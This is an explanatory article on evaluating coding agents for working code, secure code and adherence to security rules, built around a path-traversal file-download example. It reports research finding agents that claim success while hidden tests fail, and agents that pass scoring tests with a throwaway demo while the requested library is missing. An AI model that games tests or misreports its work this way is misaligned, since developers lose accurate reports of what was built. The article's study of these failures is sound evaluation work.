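# Measuring whether coding agents follow security instructions and write secure code

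## What a coding agent is asked to do and what can be scored

A coding agent is a language model that reads a project's source code, edits files and runs commands in a loop until it has completed a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. A developer who gives an agent a task wants code that works, usually also wants code that an attacker cannot abuse, and may have written security rules for the agent to follow. Researchers can score whether the code works, whether it is secure, whether the agent followed its security instructions, and how many rounds of correction it needed. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so it is easy to misjudge an agent from a single score.

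### The agent and its surroundings

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software that gives it access to files and tools and runs it in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into three phases that blend into each other: gathering context, taking action and verifying results. If asked to "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The harness adds the output of each command to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step. The developer can interrupt at any point, or wait for the end and ask for changes.

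The agent works inside a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and the record of past changes. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) takes its tasks from projects with a median size of about 70,000 lines of code and 507 files. In a project that large, the agent has to find out for itself where new code belongs and which existing functions to call.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the results. Much of the scoring relies on tests hidden from the agent, because an agent that could read them could write code that satisfies only those tests. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues give the agent an isolated copy of the project and remove the tests, the known fix, the change history and any comments that would reveal the answer. The agent may build, run and test the project as it likes. When it stops, only the files it was allowed to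 edit are moved to a second copy, where a script rebuilds the project, starts its services and runs one set of tests for functionality and another for security. A run is one complete, independent attempt. Wu and colleagues ran five of their six models in Claude Code and the sixth, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, in Codex, so any comparison between GPT-5.6-Sol and the others also compares the harnesses.

### Weaknesses and vulnerabilities

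A weakness is a type of mistake that can, under the right circumstances, lead to a vulnerability, which is an actual hole in a product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), hosted by the American research organisation MITRE, is the standard numbered catalogue of weakness types. MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of CWE-798, hard-coded credentials, such as a password that a programmer has typed into the source code, where no administrator can change it. A publicly known flaw in a particular product gets a CVE number instead, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*. Benchmark builders use both. Wu and colleagues, for example, drew 115 of their 150 scenarios from public CVEs and sorted all 150 by CWE.

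The example from here on is CWE-22, path traversal. This weakness occurs when a program builds a file path from user input and opens a file outside the folder the programmer intended. The attack usually relies on `..`, which means "the folder above" in a file path. MITRE's *CWE-22* describes a social network that stores each user's profile as a file in one folder. A visitor who enters `../../../etc/passwd` instead of a username gets out of that folder and reads the server's password file.

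### A file-download endpoint and its rule

Suppose an agent must give a web application a file-download endpoint, which is an address where users can request uploaded files by name. The uploads are stored in `/srv/app/uploads`, some of them in subfolders, so a request for `invoices/march.pdf` should return that file. The agent also has a written security instruction: "resolve the path and reject anything outside the upload folder".

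Resolving a path means working out where it leads by following every `..` and every link. Both parts of the rule matter. MITRE lists a faulty program that checks only that the path starts with `/safe_dir/`, without resolving it. The path `/safe_dir/../important.dat` passes that check but leads outside the folder. Another faulty program deletes `../` to clean the input, but removes only the first occurrence.

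The rule can reach the agent in three places. The simplest is the prompt, where the developer types it along with the task. In a long session, Claude Code summarizes the conversation when it approaches the limit of what the model can read at once, and Anthropic warns that detailed early instructions may get lost. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in a context file.

A context file is a standing instruction file in the repository, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. More than 60,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md, according to the format's website. If two AGENTS.md files conflict, the one closest to the edited code takes precedence, and an explicit prompt from the user overrides both. The format suggests a security section, but few developers seem to include one. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026)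 summarises a survey of 2,300 context files that found security requirements in only 14.5% of them. OpenSSF (2025) offers sample security instructions to copy, but warns that irrelevant ones make an assistant more likely to write superfluous or incorrect code.

The third place is a tool's reply. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) connected an agent to a server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for linking agents to outside software. The agent sends the server a description of its task, and the server returns the security requirements it selects for that task, but no ready-made code. Farinha has a stake in the idea, since he works for a secure-software company and the requirements come from his own manual. In another of his experiments, a separate agent fetched the requirements and placed them in the prompt, so the same text can reach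 the coding agent through either a tool's reply or the prompt.

Task descriptions often contain no security rule. Wu and colleagues leave out every mention of security to see what an agent does without a reminder. If the agent then writes an insecure endpoint, it may have been unable to write a proper check, or it may not have guessed that the task called for one. Farinha calls these a capability failure and a specification failure, and argues that when a benchmark has no security requirements, a low score could reflect either.

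### Four ways the task can turn out

In the worst ordinary case the agent ignores the rule, joins the folder and the requested name, and opens whatever comes out:

```python
path = os.path.join(UPLOADS, name)
return send_file(path)
```

Requests for `report.pdf` and `invoices/march.pdf` both succeed, so the functional tests pass. A request for `../../../etc/passwd` also succeeds, so the endpoint leaks files. Tests that imitate ordinary users will never find this leak, because ordinary users do not request such names. Finding it requires a security check, such as a test that sends the attack and checks the response.

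An agent can also make the protection too strict. For example, it might resolve the path and then accept a file only if the file sits directly in the upload folder. This blocks the attack, but it also blocks the legitimate request for `invoices/march.pdf`. The code would still get a perfect security score, so functional tests are needed to catch the error. Wu and colleagues point out that even an agent that writes nothing passes every security test.

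The most instructive case is code that follows the wording of the rule and is still open to attack:

```python
path = os.path.realpath(os.path.join(UPLOADS, name))
if not path.startswith(UPLOADS):
    abort(404)
```

This code resolves the path and can reject a request, but it compares characters when it should compare folders. Suppose a folder named `uploads_private` sits next to `uploads`. A request for `../uploads_private/keys.txt` resolves to `/srv/app/uploads_private/keys.txt`, which begins with `/srv/app/uploads`, so the code accepts it. Adding a slash to the end of the folder's path before comparing fixes the flaw. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability from remote*, the documentation for a rule in the company's code scanner, describes the comparison without the slash as common and gives the flaw a severity of 9.3. A security test has to try a neighbouring folder to find it,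 because the code blocks the cruder `../../../etc/passwd` attack.

The maintainers of PyMdown Extensions, a Python package for processing Markdown documents, followed much the same sequence. In 2023 they fixed a flaw that let a document include files from outside its base folder. Their original check accepted only files directly inside that folder, which broke projects with deeper subfolders. In May 2023 they loosened the check so that it compared prefixes without the slash. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2999* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, every release from then up to version 10.21.2 let a document restricted to `docs` read files in `docs_secret`. The advisory came out in July 2026. The project's 737 existing tests had not caught the problem. OSV's *GHSA-hc55-p739-j48w* (2025) describes the same kind of flaw in a file server that gives AI tools access to folders on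 a computer.

Finally, the agent may reach the correct code in stages, starting with the version that has no check. A reviewer reports that the endpoint leaks the password file, and the agent adds the prefix comparison. The reviewer then reports that the neighbouring folder is still exposed, and the agent adds the slash. The final code may be identical to that of an agent that got everything right at once, so only counting the corrections distinguishes the two agents. The difference matters to the developer, who had to find both faults and would have shipped the second if the reviewer had known only about the first. The fault report can also come from a scanner or a failing test, and OpenSSF suggests asking the assistant to find problems in its own answer and then improve it.

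### The four measures

Functional correctness is the share of tasks on which the code passes all the hidden functional tests. Researchers often extend it to pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k independent runs passes them all. Security is the share of solutions in which a security check (a scanner, an executed attack or a judging model) finds none of the weaknesses it covers. The adherence rate is the share of cases in which the agent follows an instruction, counting only cases where the instruction applies. The number of correction cycles is the number of rounds of fault reporting and revision the agent needs before its code is acceptable.

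| Version of the endpoint | Works | Secure | Rule followed | Correction cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens any path | yes | no | no | 0 |
| Accepts only files directly in the upload folder | no | yes | yes | 0 |
| Compares prefixes without the slash | yes | no | yes, by its wording | 0 |
| Compares prefixes with the slash, after two fault reports | yes | yes | yes | 2 |

Three of these four versions pass the functional tests, so those tests can't distinguish them. The security check fails both an agent that ignored the rule and an agent that tried to follow it but was off by one character. The adherence column is needed to distinguish these two failures. The agent that ignored the rule needs a reason to obey it, while the other needs a more precise rule or a better test.

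The entry "yes, by its wording" is open to dispute. A script that looks for a resolving step and a rejection step would count the rule as followed. A person could object that the code fails to reject paths outside the upload folder, since it lets a user download `keys.txt` from the neighbouring folder. Patir, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on secure code generation, call such code "compliant but vulnerable" and trace it to principles that are too abstract to settle the details of an implementation. They also describe code that does not comply but is secure by other means. An endpoint that looks files up by number in a fixed list, and never builds a path from user input, would prevent the attack without following the rule.

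### Early measurements

For some years researchers mostly measured whether generated code worked. HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, three benchmarks from 2021, run tests on short programs written by a model, and the later SWE-bench applies the same idea to whole repositories. Wu and colleagues note that none of these measures whether the code is secure. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) tested the security of code from GitHub Copilot, then a new tool that suggested the next lines of code in an editor. They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which a naive completion could introduce a known weakness, and checked the 1,689 completed programs with GitHub's scanner CodeQL and by hand. About 40% were vulnerable. In the scenario closest to the download endpoint, a Python web handler for images, 5 of 23 completions were open to path traversal, including Copilot's top-ranked suggestion.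 Pearce and colleagues chose situations that invite mistakes, so the 40% is not a rate for everyday code. They also did not score whether the programs worked, so a completion that updated a database record when the task was to delete it could still count as non-vulnerable. The Copilot of 2021 only completed text and could not run tests or revise its work, so these results are no guide to the agents of 2026, whose results come later.

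## Functional correctness: hidden tests and repeated runs

A computer can score whether code works by running tests, so this seems like the easiest of the four things to score. But a pass is only as informative as the tests, and an agent that solves a task once may fail it on another run.

### From task to verdict

Most benchmarks for coding agents follow a format that *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced. *SWE-bench* started from about 90,000 pull requests (changes that developers submit for review) in 12 popular Python projects. It kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

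For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from just before the human fix. It works until it decides to stop and produces a patch, which lists the lines it added and removed. A script applies the patch to a clean copy of the repository and runs two sets of hidden tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and should pass on the new code, so they check the requested change. Pass-to-pass tests pass on the old code and should still pass, so they catch regressions, meaning features the patch broke. The task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes.

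For the file-download endpoint, a fail-to-pass test might request `invoices/march.pdf` and compare the reply with the stored file. It fails at first because the endpoint doesn't exist yet. The pass-to-pass tests might log a user in and upload a file.

Partial credit for passing some of the hidden tests would produce much higher scores. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code five SWE-bench tasks without letting it run commands. On average, its patches passed 80% of the hidden tests, but it solved only one task in five. One failed patch passed all 644 regression tests but failed both tests for the requested change. An empty patch would have got the same result, since the old code passes every regression test by definition.

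The mechanical steps can also distort a score. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, rebuilt the software environments for 410 tasks and dropped 39 of them because the human fix failed the hidden tests. They also found that their script had missed changes that some agents had staged (marked for the next commit), which had lowered some models' scores by up to 7 percentage points.

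### Faulty tests

Hidden tests usually come from the project's own developers, who wrote them to check one particular fix, and such tests can reject good code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that engineers had already screened for such faults. The auditors looked at 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if all the others are sound. In one case the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A correct fix that uses any other name fails. (Functional tests can also reject code for being stricter than the original, which matters once security instructions are added.)

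Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, measured the effect of such unstated names on another benchmark. Parts of the code whose tests depended on an unstated name failed in 80.6% of runs, against 48.4% for comparable parts. Removing the affected tests left the ranking of the agents largely unchanged, so the unstated names mostly affected the absolute scores there. But a model that saw the original fix during training may have already learned the name. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter called `edit_only` from the release notes of Django, a Python web framework, in a task whose description did not explicitly ask for it.

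Tests can also be too weak. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) added tests for code that the existing tests never reached, then wrote plausible but wrong patches and added tests to catch them. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had previously passed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, and leading models' scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 of the tasks, found that the most common fault was tests that were too lenient. For example, one task requires that users be able to register with an invitation token and no email address,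 but both of its tests supply an email address.

### Why an agent's own passing tests prove little

Agents usually test their work before they stop, and many then report that everything passes. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 failed attempts. In 184 of them, the agent's last test run had passed and the agent had claimed success. In half of those 184, the last run was the project's own test suite, not an easy test the agent had written for itself. In at least 43 of the 300, the agent's output had already named a test that later failed in the hidden scoring. These counts show that passing self-tests and claims of success are common among failed attempts, but because the sample includes no successful attempts, they can't show how often a passing self-test is right.

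*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) distinguishes three causes. An agent may fit its code to the tests it can see, build the same misreading of the task into both its code and its tests, or leave some required behaviour untested. The prefix comparison without the slash could easily involve a shared misreading. An agent that treats the comparison as sufficient will test it with `../../../etc/passwd` and stop testing once the request is rejected.

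The experiment in *Who Verifies the Builder?* found untested behaviour but no errors in the agent's code. The agent built a document service that had to tie certain tokens to the user who requested them. The code did this correctly in every run, but none of the agent's tests checked it. When the researchers planted a fault that tied the tokens to the login session instead, all of the agent's tests still passed, but an independent verifier caught the fault.

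Agents seldom notice such errors when they later work on the same code. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had ten agents extend each feature in 2 to 10 stages without telling them whether the earlier stages had passed. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest of the ten, passed 83.6% of first stages but completed only 49.3% of the features.

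Showing agents the scoring tests would not solve this. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could check their work against the scoring tests passed them with a throwaway demo, while the library they had been asked to build was unused or missing.

### The pass@k formula

Because an agent's runs differ, researchers often run it several times on each task and report pass@k. The usual formula comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced HumanEval. Suppose the agent makes n runs at a task and c of them pass all the hidden tests. Then:

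`pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)`

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs that all failed. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that a random choice of k runs contains no success, and subtracting that from 1 gives the chance that it contains at least one. If there are fewer than k failures, every choice includes a success and the result is 1. The benchmark score is the average of this result over all tasks.

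If an agent attempts the download endpoint task 10 times and 3 runs pass, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 0.30, because 7 of the 10 runs failed. Of the 252 ways to choose five runs, 21 contain only failed runs, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

Chen and colleagues show that their formula is unbiased, while the shortcut of computing 1 − (1 − p)^k from the observed success rate p is too low on average. The shortcut gives 0.83 here. If an agent's true chance of success is 0.3 per run, its true chance of at least one success in five runs is 0.83. Over many repetitions of the ten-run experiment, their formula averages 0.83 and the shortcut averages 0.76. The shortcut is too low because it in effect allows the same failed run to be drawn twice, whereas their formula uses sets of five distinct runs.

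### Who picks the working run?

A pass@5 of 0.92 is useful to a developer only if someone can tell which of the five runs worked. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an "oracle" with prior knowledge of the hidden tests choose the best run. One of their models solved 37.7% of the problems with a single attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, choosing one that passed the tests raised this to 77.5%. Choosing the attempt with the highest average probability under the model, which needs no tests, gave only 44.5%.

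A developer could try a few ordinary requests on the download endpoint and discard the runs that fail. To choose a run that is also secure, the developer would also need tests that cover the attacks. Joint scores for working and secure code assume that such tests are available.

For a developer who runs the agent once, the relevant measure is pass@1. If the agent needs to succeed every time, it is pass^k, the chance that all k runs succeed, which is C(c, k) / C(n, k). In the example, pass^2 is 3/45, or about 0.07. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that DeepSWE-preview, an open model, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average run (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five runs (pass@5) and 15.5% in all five (pass^5).

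### Counting tests instead of runs

The formula works only if n counts independent runs. Jiang and colleagues describe a benchmark program that set n to the number of unit tests (small tests of individual pieces of code) in a single submission, and c to the number that passed. These tests all check the same code, so they are not separate attempts at the task.

In the paper's counterexample, two agents each submit one solution. The first passes 4 of 10 tests and the second passes 2 of 5, so both pass 40% of their tests and both fail the task. The misapplied pass@5 is 0.976 for the first and 1.000 for the second. The second agent's broken code gets a perfect score because its shorter test suite has only three failed tests, so any choice of five must include a passing one.

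Jiang and colleagues simulated three agents with eight runs on each of ten tasks to see how large the error could get. The misapplied formula gave scores of 0.96 to 0.98, while the correct one gave 0.00 to 0.13, an inflation of 0.85 to 0.97. The order of the agents did not change. Two of the agents are named `claude-code` and `codex`, but their results are simulated too. Jiang and colleagues call the error current practice, but they demonstrate it only in their own program, CodeBench. Bjarnason and colleagues, by contrast, use independent runs as n.

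Jiang and colleagues call their correction reliability@k. It uses n for the number of independent runs and c for the number that pass completely, which is how Chen and colleagues defined pass@k. The name is misleading for any k above 1, because one success among several failures still counts as a success. The endpoint agent that fails seven times in ten would have a reliability@5 of 0.92.

They also propose a security-adjusted version, which counts a run only if it passes all the tests and scores at least 0.80 on a scanner for seven risky code patterns. They tried it on real model output, with three agents, ten tasks and eight runs per task. The agents scored 1.000, 0.988 and 0.793 both with and without the adjustment, so no ranking changed. This is unsurprising, because each pattern found takes only one seventh off the scanner score, so code with one dangerous call still scores 0.86 and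 counts as secure. The experiment therefore can't show whether a stricter check would have separated the agents.

### Noise from single runs and small task sets

Many published scores are based on one run per task. Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much such scores vary by running 12 combinations of model, harness and settings ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of each combination's ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores still varied when the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, was set to zero, because rounding and the way servers group requests cause small differences. In one task, two runs began with the same 93 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged slightly. In one run the agent searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the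 whole folder and solved the task.

A stable overall score can hide a lot of variation in individual test results between runs. *AgentLens* (2026) repeated one configuration five times and found a standard deviation of only 0.94 in the overall score, on a 100-point scale. Yet half of the 32 test scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. In *WatchPoint* (2026), 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two equivalent runs at temperature zero.

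Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical spread they observed, reliably detecting a 2-point improvement on this benchmark takes about 9 runs per agent, and a 1-point improvement takes 36. A lead of 2 or 3 points from single runs may therefore be luck.

A benchmark score also contains error because the benchmark includes only a sample of the tasks an agent might face, and running the same tasks more times does not reduce this error. If an agent solves a share p of N tasks, the usual 95% confidence interval is roughly p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N). An agent that solves 14 of 28 tasks scores 50%, with an interval from 31% to 69%, while one that solves 100 of 200 has the same score but an interval from 43% to 57%.

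This formula is unreliable near 0% and 100%. If an agent passes 27 of 28 tasks, the formula gives an upper limit of 103%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, gives 82% to 99%, so the agent's true failure rate could still be one in six.

On 60 Python tasks in *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 led with 36.1% and GLM-4.7 came second with 27.2%, but their intervals overlapped, running from 24% to 48% and from 17% to 38%. Two agents may still differ when their intervals overlap. If both attempted the same tasks, comparing them task by task is more sensitive than comparing their intervals, because a hard task lowers both scores. Results for individual weakness types need particular care, since a set of 200 tasks may contain only a handful for path traversal.

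## How generated code is judged secure

A functional test compares a program's output with a known right answer. Security is harder to test because code is secure only if a whole class of attacks fails, and nobody can list every attack. Researchers instead scan the code for known mistakes without running it, run the code and attack it, or ask a language model whether it is secure. These methods err in different ways, so a security score depends on the method as well as the code.

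### Static scanning

A static scanner reads source code and returns a list of alerts, each usually with a line number and a CWE number. If the list is empty, the code counts as secure. CodeQL and Semgrep, two common scanners, apply prewritten rules. A simple rule matches a pattern in the text, such as a call to a dangerous function. A more elaborate rule follows data through the program. It marks the places where user input enters (sources) and where it could do damage (sinks), and raises an alert if input can travel from a source to a sink without passing a check that the rule recognises. In the file-download endpoint, the requested name is the source and `send_file` is the sink.

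Scanning takes few resources and doesn't need a working program. But programmers can write the same behaviour in many ways, and a rule covers only some of them. *CWEVAL* (Peng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a CodeQL rule for web redirects. The program should forward a user to another address only if that address belongs to `example.com`. One faulty program checks whether `.example.com` occurs anywhere in the host name, so it also accepts `a.example.com.attack.com`. CodeQL catches this. If the programmer stores the domain in a variable before making the same kind of comparison, CodeQL raises no alert, although the same attack works.

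Peng and colleagues also label one program secure and treat the scanner's warning as a false alarm, but the scanner was right. The program takes the last two parts of the host name and checks that they end in `example.com`. The last two parts of `attack-example.com` are the whole name, which ends in `example.com`, so the program would forward users to the attacker. This is the same mistake as in the download endpoint's prefix check, except that the missing character is a dot instead of a slash.

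CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta, uses scanning both to collect vulnerable code from open-source projects and to judge the code that models write. The model under test receives either the lines just before the vulnerable passage or a language model's summary of the function, and a static detector scans the code it produces. Peng and colleagues found that the detector flagged only 562 of the benchmark's 1,916 vulnerable samples (29%). Many of the samples are fragments with syntax errors and missing dependencies, which the detector handles badly. A model that reproduced one of the other 1,354 samples exactly would get credit for secure code.

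### Filtering false alarms with models

Scanners also raise alerts on harmless code. *RealSec-bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to correct for this by having models review the alerts. In each of its 105 tasks, drawn from 30 Java repositories, a model must write a function whose original version contained a vulnerability that CodeQL found and human experts confirmed. CodeQL then scans the new function. If it raises an alert, three "voter" models read the code and the alert and give their reasoning, which a judge model weighs. If the judge model classifies the alert as false with a confidence above 0.5, the function counts as secure.

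In a manual review of 89 alerts, 40 (44.9%) were real and 49 were false. Wang and colleagues report that their filter raised the share of real alerts to 81.7%, keeping 98% of the real alerts and removing 77.6% of the false ones. These figures are not quite consistent. Removing 77.6% of the false alerts leaves 11, so even if the filter kept all 40 real alerts, their share would be 78%, which is still a large improvement.

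A bigger limitation is that the filter rechecks only code that raised an alert, so it can change a verdict from "insecure" to "secure" but not the reverse. Since all 89 reviewed cases were alerts, the validation can't measure how many vulnerabilities CodeQL missed.

### Veracode's pass rate

Veracode, a company that sells code scanners, regularly publishes a security pass rate for language models. According to Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the company uses its own scanner to determine which code passes. The prompts contain no security instructions. The tasks cover four weaknesses: SQL injection (user input that changes a database command), cross-site scripting (user input that runs as code in another visitor's browser), log injection (user input that forges entries in a log file) and weak cryptography. They don't cover path traversal, so a model could leave the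 download endpoint vulnerable to it every time without lowering its score.

Veracode's July press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), put the average at 56% across more than 100 models and four rounds of testing. *AI-generated code security has stalled at 56%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the average was 55% in the first round, and adds that nearly all of the code compiled. In October, Veracode (2026) announced that the average had risen to 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

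The rise may say little about individual models. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so part of it may come from newer and stronger models joining the list. He also collected the results for each weakness:

| Weakness | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
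| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

The four October figures average 50.4%, but the headline figure is 62%. Vonk says a different weighting could explain the gap, but Veracode doesn't state one. The July figures similarly average about 49%, against a headline of 56%. From July to October, the simple average therefore rose by about one point, while the headline figure rose by six.

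Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives a total of 80 tasks, which is five for each combination of four languages and four weaknesses. If the tasks were evenly spread, the overall average would have to equal the average of the four per-weakness averages, so a different weighting would be odd.

The small task set also makes the leaderboard imprecise. One task is worth 1.25 points, and a score of 73% on 80 tasks has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 63% to 83%. The October release calls 73% a record and gives the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had already reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini in November 2025. If the October round still used 80 tasks, the difference between 72% and 73% is about one task.

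Veracode has an interest in how readers interpret these results. Vonk notes that the October post recommends a mid-priced model with the company's scanner over a top model without one. That interest doesn't make the measurements wrong. A plausible explanation for the finding that models handle SQL injection far better than log injection is that preventing SQL injection mostly means using a standard safe function, while preventing log injection means following user input through the whole program.

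### Running the attack

An executed security test runs the program, attacks it and checks whether the attack succeeds. A successful attack establishes that the vulnerability is real, at least under the conditions of the test, which a scanner's alert can't do.

CWEval, a benchmark by Peng and colleagues, has 119 short tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 CWEs. Each task describes a function, with its inputs, outputs and usually a few examples, but doesn't mention security. For the redirect task, a functional test submits `https://music.example.com/player` and passes if the program returns the same address. A security test submits `https://attack-example.com` and passes if the program falls back to `https://example.com`.

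Many attacks leave no trace in the output, so some tests check for other effects. They set a time limit to detect code that an attacker could stall. To find memory errors in C, they compile the program with a tool that reports any access outside the permitted memory. To detect SQL injection, they check whether the data are still intact.

Peng and colleagues also check the tests themselves. Each task comes with a secure solution, which must pass every test, and an insecure one, which must pass the functional tests but fail at least one security test. The insecure solution to the redirect task checks only that the host name ends in `example.com`, without requiring a dot before it. These paired solutions show that the task can be solved securely and that the tests detect at least one realistic mistake, though the tests could still miss others.

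BaxBench (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) does the same for whole web applications. It combines 28 scenarios with 14 web frameworks, which gives 392 tasks in six languages. The model writes the server side of an application to a fixed interface. Functional tests use the application as a client would. Exploit tests attack it through the same interface with inputs that experts wrote for specific weaknesses. The exploits cover 13 CWEs according to *SoK*, the review by Patir and colleagues, or 14 according to another paper from the same group.

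A pass in either benchmark means only that the attacks in the test suite failed. An untested attack may still work, as with PyMdown Extensions. Executed tests can also reject safe code. A redirect function that returned an error message when given `https://attack-example.com` would not send users to the attacker, but it would fail CWEval's test, which requires one particular address.

### Asking a model for the verdict

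*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. Its 307 tasks cover 90 CWEs in Python, C++ and JavaScript, and each task has about six functional and six security tests. The tasks are plain-language descriptions with no existing code or function names, so one model may write a command-line script and another a web server. A fixed test script couldn't run both.

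An "executor", itself driven by a language model, handles this problem:

1. It adds markers to the code so that each run leaves a trace, a record of the lines that were executed.
2. It works out whether the program is a script, a server or a module, and writes a launch script for it.
3. It runs the first functional test in an isolated container. If this fails because of a missing package or a faulty launch script, it repairs the problem and tries again. It doesn't repair errors in the generated code.
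4. Once the first test runs, it uses the same setup for all the others.

The judge, GPT-5 nano, then receives the code, the attack input, the output, the trace and a description of the required behaviour. If the code uses libraries unfamiliar to the judge, a stronger model looks up their documentation. The judge returns PASS or FAIL with a one- or two-sentence reason.

The trace is included because a vulnerability may not show in the output. Patir and colleagues describe two programs that return the same empty result after a path traversal attempt. One rejected the path, while the other tried to open the file and failed, so it might well have leaked the file on a machine where it could open it. In another case, a model tried to confine requests to one folder with Python's `os.path.join`. That function discards the folder if the user supplies an absolute path, and the trace showed the program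 listing the contents of `/usr/bin`. The first version of the download endpoint has the same flaw, so a request for `/etc/passwd` would work there without any `..`.

To validate the judge, two annotators labelled 307 verdicts by hand. The judge got 36 of them wrong, wrongly passing 16 cases and wrongly failing 20, which gives an F1 score of 0.895. F1 combines precision (the share of PASS verdicts that were right) with recall (the share of true passes that the judge passed), and a perfect judge scores 1. On the 153 verdicts that concern security rather than functional tests, F1 was 0.875. Two stronger judges did about as well on the full set, at 0.906 and 0.891, so a larger model would not fix the errors.

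The judge's accuracy varied by type of weakness. On path traversal, precision and recall were both 0.75, so one in four PASS verdicts was wrong, though this is based on only 11 cases. The judge, GPT-5 nano, is an OpenAI model, but it was stricter on code from OpenAI's GPT models. It wrongly passed about 10% of the faulty cases in that code, compared with about 20% in code from other companies' models.

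The judge's errors add up when a program has to pass every test. On security cases, the judge gave a PASS verdict to 85.7% of the true passes. If its errors were independent, a fully secure program with six security tests would get six PASS verdicts only about 40% of the time (0.857⁶). The true figure is likely higher, because the judge reads the same code each time and its errors probably aren't independent. Still, the share of tasks that DualGauge counts as fully secure may be well below the true share.

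The paper also applies two standards for passing. According to its description of the benchmark, a program passes if the attack doesn't work, whatever the defence. Under the judge's prompt, code without a security control should fail even if the attack doesn't work. The endpoint that looks up files by number in a fixed list passes under the first standard, because path traversal is impossible there. Under the second, the verdict depends on whether the judge regards the list as a control.

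### The download endpoint under all three checks

The table gives the expected verdicts for the four versions of the endpoint and for an empty file. These verdicts come from reading the code, and nobody has measured them. The last column assumes a judge that is given only the attack on the password file.

| Version | Scanner | Request for `../../../etc/passwd` | Request for `../uploads_private/keys.txt` | Judging model |
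|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens any path | alert | leaks the file | leaks the file | insecure |
| Accepts only files directly in the upload folder | depends on the rule | blocked | blocked | secure |
| Compares prefixes without the slash | depends on the rule | blocked | leaks the file | probably secure |
| Compares prefixes with the slash | depends on the rule | blocked | blocked | secure |
| Empty file | no alert | nothing leaks | nothing leaks | insecure, by the DualGauge prompt |

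All three checks catch the version without any protection. The prefix comparison without the slash is harder to catch. A scanner whose rule accepts any prefix comparison on a resolved path will miss it, and a scanner that doesn't recognise such comparisons will flag both it and the correct version. A scanner can tell the two apart only if someone has written a rule for the missing slash in the program's language.

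An executed test can catch the flaw only if the neighbouring folder also exists on the test server. Without `uploads_private/keys.txt`, the faulty endpoint returns "not found" and passes. A judge with a trace could do better, because the trace would show that the program reached `send_file`. But if the judge sees only the attack on the password file, it sees a check that worked and may well not look for other attacks.

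None of the three checks penalises the second version for refusing `invoices/march.pdf`. The empty file passes the scan and both attacks. DualGauge's strict prompt should reject the empty file because it contains no control. This is an argument for the strict standard, even though that standard can be unfair to the fixed list.

### Why a security rate misleads on its own

Broken programs are common and, like an empty file, can be counted as secure. In their BaxBench experiments, Patir and colleagues found that many generated applications didn't run well enough to be attacked. They chose not to report a separate security rate because it would have counted applications as secure when their exploit tests could not run.

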